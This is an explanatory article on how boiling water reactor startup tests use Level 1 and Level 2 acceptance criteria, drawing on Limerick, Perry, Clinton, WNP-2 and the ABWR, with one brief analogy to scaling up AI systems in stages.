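# Level 1 and Level 2 Acceptance Criteria in Nuclear Startup Testing, and Their Possible Use for AI

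## How a new reactor is brought to full power

The initial test program of a nuclear power plant covers all testing of a new reactor from the end of construction to commercial operation. The startup tests, which are the later part of the program, begin when the crew loads the first fuel. During these tests, operators raise the reactor in steps from zero to 100 percent of its rated power, and engineers check the results against written acceptance criteria. Boiling water reactors have two levels of criteria. If a result misses a Level 1 criterion, the plant is put on hold until the problem is resolved. A Level 2 miss requires an investigation, but testing may continue. Developers who scale up AI systems in steps face a similar decision about which bad results should stop the next step.

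### How a boiling water reactor makes and changes power

In a boiling water reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei in the fuel, and each split releases heat and more neutrons, which keep the chain reaction going. Water flows up through the core, and part of it boils. The steam drives a turbine and generator, a condenser turns it back into water, and feedwater pumps return the water to the reactor vessel. The water in the core also slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily than fast ones.

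Operators can change the power by moving the control rods or changing the coolant flow. Control rods absorb neutrons, so power rises as the rods come out of the core and falls as they go in. Driving all of them in at once is called a scram, and it stops the chain reaction within seconds. When the recirculation pumps push water through the core faster, they sweep out steam bubbles. These slow neutrons less well than liquid water does, so power climbs until extra boiling restores the balance.

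Engineers plot the state of the reactor on a power-flow map, with core flow on the horizontal axis and power on the vertical axis. If the rods stay in place while the flow changes, the reactor moves along a sloping curve called a rod line. The 75 percent rod line, for instance, reaches 75 percent power at full flow.

Philadelphia Electric Company's *Report of Initial Plant Startup* (1986) gives an unusually full account of the startup of Limerick Unit 1, a General Electric boiling water reactor upriver from Philadelphia. According to the report, the core holds 764 fuel bundles and 185 control rods. At full power, the reactor produces 3,293 megawatts of heat, from which the generator makes 1,092 megawatts of electricity.

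### From the first tests to 5 percent power

Preoperational tests take place before any fuel is loaded into the vessel. Crews run pumps, valves and control systems, first individually and then together. At Limerick, these tests ran from July 1982 to October 1984. The *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2* is the safety document for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a later design than Limerick's. It lists several aims for this phase, including running new equipment long enough for manufacturing and installation defects to show, collecting baseline data, and giving the permanent staff practice.

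Some of a plant's behaviour can be tested only once the reactor is fuelled. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives examples in *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013): how the valves in the main steam lines behave at high flow, how the plant responds when the turbine suddenly loses all its electrical load, and how the fuel and control rods perform.

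Limerick received a low-power licence on 26 October 1984, began loading fuel that night, and finished on 13 November. The crew then fitted the vessel head, pressure-tested the vessel, and began the first reactor startup at 23:05 on 21 December. A little over four hours later the reactor reached initial criticality, the point at which the chain reaction first sustains itself but the reactor produces almost no power.

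Heatup began on 30 December. The operators used a small amount of nuclear heat to bring the vessel towards its working temperature and pressure, stopping on the way. At 275 degrees Fahrenheit, staff inspected the piping to see whether it could expand freely. At 600 and again at 800 pounds per square inch, they timed how fast selected control rods went in. The reactor first reached rated temperature and pressure on 10 January 1985. It had its first scram three weeks later, because technicians disturbed a sensing line while connecting an instrument to it. The protection system's water-level gauges shared that line, and the disturbance registered as low water.

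Low-power testing ends at 5 percent of rated power. Limerick's operators finished it in March 1985. During retests in April, they also spun the main turbine for the first time and connected the generator to the grid. The reactor then stood idle until 8 August, when the plant received its full-power licence.

### Power ascension

Between 5 and 100 percent power, Limerick's test program used six test conditions, each a region of the power-flow map in which the crew had to carry out a given set of tests. The program grouped these conditions into four test plateaus, A to D. The plant could not go beyond Test Condition 1 during Plateau A or beyond Test Condition 2 during Plateau B, and so on. Each plateau ended with a review before the next could start.

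| Test condition | Region of the power-flow map | Plateau | Dates of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 20 percent power, recirculation pumps near minimum speed | A | 10–16 August 1985 |
| 2 | Between the 45 and 75 percent rod lines, low pump speed | B | 22 August–16 September 1985 |
| 3 | Between the 45 and 75 percent rod lines, 80 to 100 percent of rated flow | C | 24 September–14 November 1985 |
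| 4 | Pumps off, water circulating naturally, close to the 100 percent rod line | D | 30 November 1985 |
| 5 | Close to the 100 percent rod line, at the low end of the flow-control range | D | 26–30 November 1985 |
| 6 | 95 to 100 percent power, 95 to 100 percent of rated flow | D | 3 December 1985–23 January 1986 |

Limerick ran its test conditions out of numerical order, doing Test Condition 5 before 4, because the operators entered natural circulation by tripping both recirculation pumps while the reactor was at Test Condition 5. One delay was legal rather than technical. On 16 August a federal appeals court stayed the full-power licence, and the operators had to go back below 5 percent power until the court lifted the stay five days later. A warranty run of about six days followed Test Condition 6, and the company declared commercial operation on 1 February 1986.

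Many startup tests involve watching and calibrating, but in others the crew deliberately disturbs the plant. The crew tripped the turbine, abruptly cutting off its steam, at 21.5, 50, 75 and 99 percent power. They also cut the plant off from outside electricity at 20 percent, shut the reactor down from a panel outside the control room, and closed all the main steam isolation valves at about 92 percent. Eight of the reactor's twelve scrams between January 1985 and January 1986 were planned.

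### Why the climb has stages

The turbine trips best show why a test at low power cannot replace the same test at higher power. Limerick's bypass valves can send 25 percent of rated steam flow around the turbine and into the condenser. When the turbine was tripped at 21.5 percent power, the valves could take all the steam and the reactor kept running. At 50 percent power, there was more steam than the valves could take, and the reactor scrammed.

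Some faults also appear only at high power. On 8 December 1985, in Test Condition 6, one recirculation pump suddenly sped up after operators reset its speed control. The added flow raised the reactor's power, and the protection system scrammed the reactor on a high neutron reading. After the turbine trip from 99 percent power in January, the plant went into an outage to replace a relief valve and a failed expansion joint in the turbine's steam piping. The company's chronology lists no such repair after the trips from 50 and 75 percent, but it does not attribute the broken joint to the January trip, so the link to high power is only suggestive. The pattern is also loose, since one of the four unplanned scrams came during heatup and another at 3 percent power during a restart.

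The possible consequences of a failure also grow with power. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments, called fission products, and a reactor that has run longer and at higher power contains more of them. They keep giving off heat after a scram. After a long run at full power, this decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of the previous output, which for a reactor of Limerick's size is about 200 megawatts that the cooling systems have to remove. After an equally long run at 5 percent power, it would be about 10 megawatts. Fuel at high power is also hotter, so it holds more heat when something interrupts the cooling. Chemists at Limerick could track part of the build-up of fission products in the reactor water, where radioactive iodine rose about fivefold between 28 percent power and nearly full power but stayed thousands of times below its limit.

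According to the NRC, staff can correct a design or construction fault more easily if the reactor has so far produced little power and few fission products. The agency's guidance is to order the startup tests so that the safety of the plant never depends entirely on untested equipment. Some faults appear only at full power, but raising power in stages means that the crew faces them with protective systems that have already worked at lower power.

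The same guidance also says the ascent should be "orderly and expeditious", because a plant that cannot finish in a reasonable time may have poor operators or a basic design problem. Earlier schedules typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational tests and three for startup tests. Limerick took fifteen months from first fuel to commercial operation, although nearly four of those months passed between the April retests and the full-power licence.

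### The legal basis in the United States

Criterion XI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal quality assurance rules for nuclear plants, requires a test program that identifies all the testing needed to show that structures, systems and components will perform satisfactorily in service. The plant must carry out that testing under written procedures that include the acceptance limits from the design documents, so the limits are set before the test begins and the crew on shift cannot choose them.

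An applicant for an operating licence must also describe its plans for preoperational testing and initial operations in the final safety analysis report, the document on which the NRC bases its safety review. By convention, these plans go in Chapter 14. Once the NRC has issued the licence, the owner cannot drop tests at will. Limerick's low-power licence required prior NRC approval for any major change to the startup tests. Its full-power licence let the company make changes under 10 CFR 50.59, a rule that allows some changes without prior approval, provided the company reported them within a month. The company made three such changes. One was to close the steam isolation valves at about 92 percent power instead of the "about 100%" specified in the safety analysis report. Limerick's Technical Specifications, the legally binding operating limits attached to the licence, required the startup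 report.

Regulatory Guide 1.68 (currently Revision 4, the 2013 document already cited) is guidance, and an applicant may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the regulations. The guide recommends that licensees set hold points during power ascension, at which designated people evaluate and approve the results so far. For pressurized water reactors, the other common type, there should be hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power at least. For boiling water reactors, the guide calls only for "appropriate" combinations of power and flow, so the applicant chooses regions like Limerick's six.

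The guide was first issued in 1973. NRC staff reviewed it in February 2023 and found no fault with its technical content, but decided to revise it to merge it with two companion guides, on remote shutdown and on instrument air, and to reflect newer international standards. They planned to publish a draft by mid-2024. NRC still listed Revision 4 as current in November 2025, and neither a draft nor a Revision 5 appears to have come out since.

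The regulations above the guide may change sooner. The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an Appendix T as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B for applicants who meet certain conditions. It would grade quality assurance requirements by how much each component matters to safety. The proposal would also let licensees use numerical risk estimates to justify changes under 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation Limerick used to change its startup tests. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date of the final rule, so Appendix B and its Criterion XI remain unchanged for now.

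### Who runs the tests and who judges them

Philadelphia Electric Company owned and operated Limerick and, as the licence holder, was responsible for the test program. General Electric was the reactor vendor. Bechtel designed the rest of the plant and built it.

The *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2* describes how such organizations usually divide the work. A temporary startup group plans, performs and documents the tests. Most of its members come from the owner's departments, so that what they learn stays with the plant, and the vendor and the builder lend others. The vendor supplies test specifications with the acceptance criteria for its own equipment, and its site manager reviews and approves the procedures and results for that equipment. A coordinating group with members from the owner, the vendor and others reviews the procedures. This group and plant management must both give final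 approval of the results. At Limerick, the plant's standing Plant Operations Review Committee had final authority over resolving and closing issues the tests left open.

The NRC is outside this chain. It issues the licences, receives the approved test procedures about 60 days before they are used, and sends inspectors to verify that the licensee meets its licence conditions from the loading of the first fuel bundle through power ascension. Under Regulatory Guide 1.68, the licensee designates the people who decide whether to go from one power level to the next.

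## What Level 1 and Level 2 criteria are

An acceptance criterion is a condition that a test result must meet. Philadelphia Electric Company used two kinds at Limerick. Quantitative criteria set a number, such as a maximum temperature or a flow rate with a tolerance. Qualitative criteria concern whether an event happens, such as whether a pump starts automatically when it should. Both kinds can be Level 1 or Level 2, and the level determines what the crew must do when a result doesn't meet the criterion.

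### The two definitions

At Limerick, a Level 1 criterion usually concerns a value that the designers assigned to a process variable, a measurable quantity such as pressure, flow or speed. If the plant misses a Level 1 criterion, the operators put it in a "suitable hold condition" until engineers resolve the problem, though tests compatible with the hold continue. The crew then repeats the relevant tests to verify that the plant meets the criterion.

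A Level 2 criterion concerns how engineers expect a system to perform. If the system does not meet the criterion, they investigate the measurements and the calculations used to predict its performance. The plans for operating and testing do not necessarily change.

Each definition covers both what a criterion is about and what happens if a test result misses it. The shutdown margin test at Clinton Power Station (CPS), a General Electric boiling water reactor in Illinois, shows how the two are connected. Under the Level 1 criterion in CPS's *Initial Test Program* (2005), the core must stay subcritical (unable to sustain a chain reaction) by a set margin even with its most powerful control rod fully withdrawn. Without that margin, a single stuck rod could prevent the operators from shutting the reactor down. The Level 2 criterion is that when the crew withdraws more rods, the reactor becomes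 critical close to the point that physicists predicted. If the result misses only this prediction, the operators can still shut the reactor down with the required margin, so they have no urgent reason to stop. But either the measurement or the calculation is off, and engineers need to find out which.

The two levels can also set different standards for the same instrument, so that a reading meets either one and misses the other. Clinton's average power range monitors measure reactor power from the neutrons in the core and send their readings to the protection system. Under Level 1, they must read at least as high as the true power, because a monitor that reads low would trigger a scram too late. Under Level 2, they should agree with a separate calculation of the reactor's heat output to within 2 percent of rated power. A monitor that reads too high by 5 percent of rated power can therefore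 pass Level 1 and miss Level 2, and its error would only make a scram come early. One that reads too low by 1 percent of rated power is within the Level 2 tolerance but misses Level 1.

Some tests have criteria at only one level. Limerick's chemistry test has no Level 2 criteria. Clinton's test of the process computer, which calculates conditions in the core for the operators, has no Level 1 criteria.

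A hold restricts the plant without stopping the program. A crew holding at 50 percent power could still take water samples or calibrate instruments, but it could not go to 75 percent for the next turbine trip. The words "not necessarily" in the Level 2 definition leave managers free to stop if they think a miss is serious enough. Even if they continue, a Level 2 miss can cause delay. At Limerick, staff had to resolve all the test exceptions from one plateau before the review that allowed testing at the next.

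### How the definitions vary between plants

Perry Nuclear Power Plant's *Initial Test Program* (2003) describes the original startup program of another General Electric boiling water reactor, in Ohio. Its definition of Level 1 is stricter than Limerick's about the condition in which the plant may be held. Limerick requires only a "suitable" hold condition, while Perry requires staff to judge the condition satisfactory and safe "based upon prior testing". The difference matters most when a test goes wrong at a power level the plant has just reached. Staff have little evidence about how the plant behaves there, so Perry's rule would make it hard to justify staying unless other tests had already covered the same conditions. Returning to a power level where testing had gone well would be easier to defend.

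The general definitions at Limerick, at Perry and in the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) design include no rule on when operators must reduce power. At Perry, operating procedures, test procedures or the Technical Specifications "may guide" the decision on what to do. Individual tests can have more specific rules. Clinton's reactor core isolation cooling system, for example, is a steam-driven pump that supplies water to the reactor vessel when the normal supply is unavailable. Its Level 1 criteria include reaching the required flow within 30 seconds of an automatic start. If the system misses any of its Level 1 criteria, the plant can keep running, but only at a restricted power level, which engineers read from a chart of the system's capacity and starting time. A reactor at lower power produces less decay heat, which is presumably why a weaker or slower pump is acceptable there.

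The wording also differs on what happens after a miss:

| | Limerick | Perry | ABWR (2010 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold after a Level 1 miss | "Suitable" | Satisfactory and safe, judging by earlier tests | "Suitable" |
| Retest after a Level 1 fix | Crew repeats the relevant tests | Crew repeats the relevant part of the test | Crew "may" repeat the relevant tests |
| Investigation after a Level 2 miss | Measurements and predictions | Equipment adjustments, measurements and analysis | Engineering evaluation, for example of measurements and predictions |
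| Level 2 miss that persists | Not covered in the definition | Control engineers may document it and recommend what to do, if it concerns a controller | Engineers may document it, if overall system performance is acceptable |
| Third level | No | Yes | No |

Perry's rule for Level 2 criteria that remain unmet applies to controllers, which automatically adjust things such as flow and pressure. Engineers tune these by trial, and a setting that improves one response can worsen another. The *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2* extends the same option to any Level 2 criterion, but neither document allows it for Level 1. An ABWR could therefore finish its startup program with some Level 2 criteria still unmet if engineers explained why its overall performance was acceptable.

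Perry also records Level 1 and Level 2 misses differently. After a Level 1 miss, the report on the eventual successful test must describe how staff resolved the problem. If the plant eventually meets all the Level 2 criteria in a test, the report need not mention an earlier miss unless it has some educational value. A count of Level 2 misses taken from Perry's final test reports could therefore be too low.

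Level 3 criteria at the Perry Nuclear Power Plant cover subsystems, individual components and the inner loops of control systems. A whole system's performance depends on the combined performance of its parts, so staff can accept a component that is slightly worse than specified if an adjustment elsewhere makes up for it. If a test misses a Level 3 criterion but the plant meets all the Level 1 and Level 2 criteria, the crew notes the miss in the report and does not have to repeat the test. Perry does not use Level 3 for systems that protect the fuel or the reactor vessel.

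Perry's control rod drive test has criteria at all three levels. Level 1 caps how fast a rod can be withdrawn from the core, because faster withdrawal raises the power faster. Level 2 sets a range for the speed of both insertion and withdrawal. One Level 3 criterion limits how much the flow in the rods' hydraulic drive system may change as reactor pressure rises. Missing that criterion would matter little if the rods still moved and scrammed as they should.

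### Where the scheme came from

General Electric probably devised the two levels, but it is uncertain when they were first used. Limerick's first startup test began on 18 October 1984, so the scheme is at least that old. It may be much older, since General Electric had been supplying commercial boiling water reactors for more than twenty years by then.

The evidence that the two levels came from General Electric is indirect. Limerick, Perry and Clinton had different owners, and Limerick and Clinton had different architect-engineers, Bechtel and Sargent & Lundy. But General Electric supplied all three reactors, and all three plants used the same two levels. Perry and Clinton also had the same Level 1 limit on rod withdrawal speed, 3.6 inches per second. For the limits on scram times, Perry Nuclear Power Plant refers directly to General Electric's startup test specifications, which are the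 most likely common source. Federal quality assurance rules require acceptance limits but do not sort them into grades, so the grading appears to have come from General Electric rather than the regulator.

### Scrams, licence limits and checks before fuel loading

Several other kinds of reactor limit are easy to confuse with Level 1 criteria. One is the scram setpoint, the measured value at which the protection system automatically drives in the control rods. This happens within moments and without human judgement, but people identify a Level 1 miss by comparing test data with a criterion, and they then choose the hold condition.

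A scram and a Level 1 failure can each occur without the other. When Limerick's crew tripped the turbine at 50 percent power, the reactor scrammed as planned, and the scram was not in itself a failure. One of Clinton's Level 1 criteria requires the average power range monitors to trigger a scram at or below 15 percent power in startup mode. If technicians found a monitor set to 18 percent, it would fail that criterion even though no scram had occurred.

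Technical Specifications bind the owner by law for as long as the plant operates, whereas Level 1 criteria apply to the startup tests. Some Level 1 criteria come from the Technical Specifications, but many have no counterpart in the licence. The control rod test in *Specific Information to be Included in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, an edition of the ABWR's test chapter, has Level 1 limits of both kinds. The limit on withdrawal speed comes from the design specification for the rod drives, and the limit on scram time, measured near working pressure, comes from the Technical Specifications.

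Limerick's chemistry test shows the overlap more fully. Its Level 1 criteria require the plant to keep chemical factors within the Technical Specifications and to keep the radioactivity of its gas and liquid releases within licence limits. If the plant breaks one of these limits, the owner has two duties at once. Under the test program, the operators must hold and later retest. Under 10 CFR 50.36, the federal regulation on Technical Specifications, an owner that fails to meet a limiting condition for operation must shut the reactor down or take whatever remedial action the specifications allow. (Limiting conditions for operation are the minimum equipment and performance that the licence requires for safe operation.)

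If the licence and the test procedure conflict, the owner must follow the licence, because a test procedure cannot excuse the owner from a licence condition. For example, if the Technical Specifications require a shutdown, the crew cannot choose to hold at power instead. Even after complying with the licence, the crew must still show in a retest that the plant meets the Level 1 criterion before the hold can end.

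The same chemistry test has a Level 1 criterion based on the fuel warranty. A warranty is a commercial agreement, so breaking its limits would not by itself violate the licence. In that case, the test program, rather than the licence, stops the power increase. Level 1 criteria therefore protect the owner's investment as well as public safety, and the label alone doesn't show which of these a missed criterion concerns.

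A Level 2 limit can still have legal force. At Clinton, one Level 2 criterion requires certain trip devices on the core isolation cooling system to operate at the value in the Technical Specifications. These devices shut off steam to the pump if the flow is too high, as it would be after a pipe break. In the ABWR edition with the rod drive limits, the Level 2 tolerance for the power monitors also comes from the Technical Specifications. If an instrument missed one of these criteria, other testing could continue under the test program, but the owner would still have to do whatever the licence required. The crew therefore has to check a failed result against both its level and the licence.

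Newer American plants also have to meet a set of criteria before they load fuel. The NRC licensed Limerick under an older two-step process, issuing a construction permit in 1974 and an operating licence a decade later. Since 1989, applicants have been able to seek a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. This licence includes a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) used to show that the plant was built as approved. According to *Specific Information to be Included in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, the NRC allows fuel loading only after verifying that the plant has satisfied all of them.

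The owner may ask the NRC for permission to load fuel before finishing some preoperational tests that are not on the list, if it identifies the unfinished parts, gives technical reasons for the delay and says when it will complete them. Level 1 criteria mostly apply later, once the reactor has fuel and can produce power. The owner's staff judge Level 1 results and choose the hold condition, whereas the NRC decides whether a plant has met its ITAAC.

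### The NRC's criticism in 1991

In 1991 General Electric was seeking NRC approval for the ABWR as a standard design, which future owners could build without a new review of the whole design. NRC staff discussed the draft test chapter with the company on 7 May. Two weeks later, the company replied to the staff's comments in *GE Responses to GE/NRC May 7, 1991 Meeting* (Mitchell, 1991).

Under the draft, missing some criteria would put the plant in a hold, while missing others might lead only to further analysis of the data. The staff called the distinction between these types of criteria "unclear" and asked General Electric to separate them in the general section and in the description of each startup test. They also asked General Electric to state what would happen if a result failed to meet each type.

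The company replied that the startup administrative manual, which the future owner would supply, would describe the specific actions. But in the covering letter, Mitchell listed the item among those the company still had to answer, and promised the remaining responses by the end of June.

General Electric gave a similar answer when the staff asked whose approval a plant would need before going to the next test plateau. The company replied that the owner would have to specify this, because it depended on how the owner organized its personnel. That answer is reasonable for a design that has no owner yet, but it is less convincing as a reason for leaving the criteria unlabelled. Whether a limit comes from the design or from a prediction depends on the reactor, which General Electric knew better than any future owner.

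The staff also objected that many of the criteria were imprecise. Some test descriptions required equipment only to "function properly" or to stay within "specified tolerances". General Electric had not yet settled on an answer, but Mitchell noted that the company had expected to provide precise criteria through the ITAAC. That could help with tests before fuel loading, but the ITAAC have to be complete before the reactor runs, so they were less suited to criteria that a plant has to meet at power.

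The November 2010 text of the *ABWR Design Control Document/Tier 2* resolves part of the complaint. Its general section defines Level 1 and Level 2 and gives the basic response to each. The startup test descriptions list their criteria under these two headings, with "Not Applicable" where a test has none at that level. General Electric and its successor, GE Hitachi, were able to label the criteria this way without knowing who would own the plant.

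As in 1991, the details of the response are in the owner's startup administrative manual, which must set out the specific actions for missed criteria and other test exceptions, and the requirements for moving past hold points. The chapter also omits many of the numbers. Perry and Clinton give 3.6 inches per second for the fastest permitted rod withdrawal, but *Specific Information to be Included in Final Safety Analysis Reports* refers the reader to the design specification. The NRC can see the actual values in the detailed test procedures it receives from the owner.

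## How the criteria are set, with worked examples

The startup reports of plants that were built give the numbers that the ABWR chapter omits. Washington Public Power Supply System's *Washington Nuclear Plant* (1985) gives criteria and measured results for Washington Nuclear Plant 2 (WNP-2), a General Electric boiling water reactor near Richland, Washington. It covers Test Conditions 2 and 3, when the crew ran the reactor at up to about 75 percent power. Some of WNP-2's limits come from the licence or an engineering code, and others from predictions of how the plant would respond or from ordinary rules for tuning controllers.

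### A pump test with criteria at both levels

WNP-2's test of the reactor core isolation cooling system, a steam-driven emergency pump, has criteria at both levels. Under Level 1, the pump must deliver at least 600 gallons a minute within 30 seconds of an automatic start, and its turbine must not trip or lose its steam supply. Under Level 2, oscillations in speed or flow must die away with a decay ratio of at most 0.25, and the turbine's speed must not exceed its rated value by more than 5 percent. Two more Level 2 criteria cover steam leaks at the turbine's seals and the setting of the switch that cuts off steam after a pipe break.

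The Level 1 criteria concern whether enough water arrives in time to replace what decay heat boils away. Boiling off 600 gallons a minute removes very roughly 95 megawatts. In a reactor of Limerick's size, decay heat falls to about that level within a few minutes of a scram. This rough estimate is not the designers' derivation, but it shows why a shortfall in flow would matter.

The flow requirement applies at any reactor pressure from 150 pounds per square inch to normal working pressure. At low pressure the turbine has little steam to drive it, and at high pressure the pump has to push water in against more resistance. The crew made one cold start at 150 pounds per square inch and another at 41 percent power, and the system met all the criteria.

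In both runs, the pump took water from a storage tank and returned it there, so no water entered the reactor. In similar tests at Perry Nuclear Power Plant, engineers partly close a valve so that the pump works against a pressure about 100 pounds per square inch above that of the vessel, as it would in a real injection. Perry also requires two successful cold starts in a row that send water into the vessel. Two successes are modest evidence of reliability, since a pump with a one-in-four chance of failing each start would pass both 56 percent of the time.

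### The decay ratio

When a controller changes a flow or a speed, the value often overshoots, swings back and oscillates before it settles. The decay ratio is the height of one peak divided by the height of the previous peak on the same side, with both heights measured from the settled value:

decay ratio = (second peak − settled value) / (first peak − settled value)

Suppose the flow peaks at 650 gallons a minute, peaks again at 610 and settles at 600. The peaks are 50 and 10 gallons a minute above the settled flow, so the decay ratio is 10/50, or 0.20, which meets the Level 2 criterion. Dividing the raw readings, 610 by 650, would give 0.94, which doesn't measure how fast the oscillation dies away.

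At a ratio of 0.25, each peak is a quarter the height of the one before, so after four cycles less than half a percent of the original swing remains. Control engineers have used this target since the 1940s as a compromise, because gentler settings reduce overshoot but make a controller slower to correct a disturbance.

A decay ratio of 1 means that the oscillation never dies away, and above 1 it grows. WNP-2's controllers for pressure, water level and recirculation flow have Level 1 and Level 2 criteria based on this ratio. Level 1 requires that their response not diverge, which in practice means a ratio no higher than 1, and Level 2 requires a ratio no higher than 0.25. A controller with a ratio of 0.4 settles, but more slowly than expected. With a ratio of 1.1, the swings would grow until a scram or a physical limit stopped them.

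### Two hypothetical runs of the pump test

The figures below are invented, but the criteria are WNP-2's.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow 30 seconds after the start | 615 gallons a minute | 560 gallons a minute |
| Turbine trip | No | No |
| Highest speed peak | 3 percent above rated | 2 percent above rated |
| First two flow peaks, measured from the settled value | 40 and 16 gallons a minute | 40 and 6 gallons a minute |
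| Decay ratio | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Outcome | Misses Level 2 only | Misses Level 1 only |

After Run A, the crew can go on with other tests while engineers investigate. The engineers would probably check the recording first, because a noisy flow signal can look like an oscillation, and then check the controller's settings. If they change the settings, they repeat the run to see whether the ratio has come down.

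Run B was the smoother of the two runs, but its flow was too low. The operators must therefore put the plant on hold until engineers find the cause and a repeat run reaches 600 gallons a minute within the required time. Perry Nuclear Power Plant has the same restricted-power rule for a flow shortfall as Clinton.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

Philadelphia Electric Company explains that a numerical criterion can be a maximum, a minimum or a tolerance around a value. The pump's 600 gallons a minute is a minimum, so a higher flow at 30 seconds would still meet the criterion.

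The scram test at WNP-2 has a maximum time but no minimum. Each control rod must go from fully withdrawn to position 05, about nine-tenths of the way in, within 7.0 seconds. Washington Public Power Supply System timed four rods on two occasions and measured times between 2.33 and 2.64 seconds. Staff picked these four because they had been the slowest in earlier tests or had behaved unusually, so the other rods were probably at least as fast.

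Under the criterion, the 7.0 seconds start when the valves that trigger the rod's movement lose power. They don't include the 0.077 seconds the protection system takes to cut that power after a reading reaches the scram setpoint. This delay hardly matters with more than four seconds to spare, but some other criteria allow only tenths of a second.

The main steam isolation valves have both a minimum and a maximum closing time. Each of the four steam lines has two of these valves, one after the other. Closing too slowly after a pipe break lets more steam escape, along with any radioactivity in it, while closing too fast makes the steam back up and the reactor pressure jump. WNP-2's Level 1 criteria therefore require every valve to close in 2.5 to 5.0 seconds. The average closing time for the faster valve in each line must also be at least 3.0 seconds.

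The criterion uses the average closing time of the faster valve in each line, presumably because flow in a line stops when its first valve shuts, and the pressure surge depends on all four lines together. The upper limit applies to every valve because either valve in a line might have to close it alone. The measured times ranged from 3.21 to 4.16 seconds, and the faster valves averaged 3.49 seconds.

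Another two-sided Level 1 criterion applies when both recirculation pumps trip. For six seconds, the flow must stay between two curves. If it falls too slowly, the reactor's power stays high for longer, and if it falls too fast, the fuel gets less cooling during a pipe-break accident. (In the actual test the flow fell faster than the lower curve allowed, which General Electric's engineers accepted after analysis.)

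Under Level 1, the average power range monitors must never read below the true power, which is also Clinton's criterion. Level 2 allows their readings to differ by up to 7 percent of rated power, in either direction, from the calculated heat output or from a minimum reading based on how unevenly power is spread through the core. When the heat output is the reference, a monitor that meets both criteria reads between 0 and 7 percent of rated power too high. Clinton's tolerance was 2 percent, so an instrument error that passes at this plant could fail at Clinton.

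During Test Condition 2, staff at WNP-2 set the monitors to trigger a scram at a reading of 75 percent. A monitor that read 7 points high would trigger the scram at a true power of 68 percent, and one that read 7 points low would trigger it at 82 percent.

A Level 1 limit can also be one end of the Level 2 range. At Perry Nuclear Power Plant, the Level 2 range for rod speed is 3.0 plus or minus 0.6 inches per second, and its upper end, 3.6, is also the Level 1 maximum. A rod that withdraws at 2.2 inches per second fails only Level 2, but one at 3.8 fails both. Testers time the rod with a stopwatch. A full 12-foot stroke takes 40 seconds at 3.6 inches per second and 60 seconds at 2.4.

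### A turbine trip

When a turbine trips, its stop valves close in about a tenth of a second. The steam backs up and raises the pressure in the reactor, which collapses some of the steam bubbles in the core, so the power surges until the control rods go in. The plant limits the surge by opening the bypass valves and tripping the recirculation pumps, which lets steam bubbles build up again.

For trips from above 50 percent power, WNP-2 has Level 1 criteria on the timing of two actions. The bypass valves must begin to open within 0.1 seconds of the turbine valves starting to close, and must reach 80 percent capacity within 0.3 seconds. The circuit breakers must cut power to the recirculation pumps in less than 0.19 seconds. Another criterion is that the feedwater system must not flood the steam lines.

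Other criteria limit the size of the surge. Under Level 2, the rise in reactor pressure during the first 30 seconds must not exceed the engineers' prediction, while Level 1 allows it to exceed the prediction by up to 25 pounds per square inch. The criteria for heat flux, the rate at which heat leaves the fuel, work the same way, with a Level 1 allowance of 2 percent of the rated value. If engineers predicted a pressure rise of 100 pounds per square inch, a measured rise of 90 would meet both criteria, 110 would miss only Level 2, and 130 would miss both.

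A mistake in the calculated prediction therefore shifts both limits. If the correct prediction in this example were 80 instead of 100, a rise of 120 would still pass Level 1, even though it was 40 above the correct figure.

According to Perry Nuclear Power Plant, engineers start these predictions from the actual power and pressure at the time of the test. They use measured values for the speed of the control rods and the delay before the scram signal. For other equipment, they assume the worst performance that the design or the Technical Specifications allow.

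Most of the assumptions are pessimistic, so the real pressure rise should be below the prediction. Even a small excess suggests that something is wrong with the plant or the model and is worth investigating. Using measured rod speeds also makes the test more sensitive. If the prediction assumed the slowest rods the limit allows, fast rods like WNP-2's could keep the pressure rise well below the prediction even if the bypass valves were faulty.

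Several other Level 2 criteria concern how well the plant recovers. For the first three minutes, the main steam isolation valves must stay open without operator help, and high water level should not trip the feedwater pumps. The plant must also switch its own electrical loads to another supply.

### Margin and measurement error

Margin is the difference between a result and its limit. The slowest rod at WNP-2 took 2.64 seconds against a limit of 7.0, a margin of 4.36 seconds. A large margin leaves room for wear, conditions worse than those in the test, and measurement error.

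Some Level 2 criteria require a minimum margin to an event that Level 1 forbids. In one WNP-2 test, the crew trips a single recirculation pump and then restarts it. Level 1 requires that the reactor not scram during the restart. Level 2 requires the neutron reading to stay at least 7.5 percentage points below its scram setting, and the heat flux at least 5 points below its own. The measured margins were 40 and 24 points. A neutron margin of only 3 points would have met Level 1 but failed Level 2, alerting engineers that the reactor had come close to a scram.

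The vibration test for the parts inside the reactor vessel uses Level 2 as a simple check before a more detailed one. Under Level 2, the peak stress must not exceed 10,000 pounds per square inch, which is low enough for a part to withstand the vibration throughout its design life. Level 1 permits a higher stress if the part's fatigue usage factor, the share of its fatigue life that the vibration would use up, is no more than 1.0. A part that exceeds the Level 2 limit may therefore still be sound, but engineers have to calculate its fatigue usage factor to find out.

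In the relief valve test, Level 1 covers the combined capacity of all the valves and Level 2 also covers each valve. One valve passed less steam than its Level 2 minimum, but the combined capacity was still about 16 percent above the Level 1 requirement. A separate Level 1 criterion covers the valves that automatically reduce the reactor's pressure in an emergency. These valves must have enough capacity even without the largest one, so the limit allows for one failure.

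Measurement error reduces the margin. Suppose the flow meter in the pump test is accurate to within 15 gallons a minute. If the meter reads 605, the true flow could be as low as 590, and only a reading of at least 615 shows that the flow has reached 600. Engineers can allow for the error in the limit or in the reading, but they need to agree on which, or they may count it twice or leave it out.

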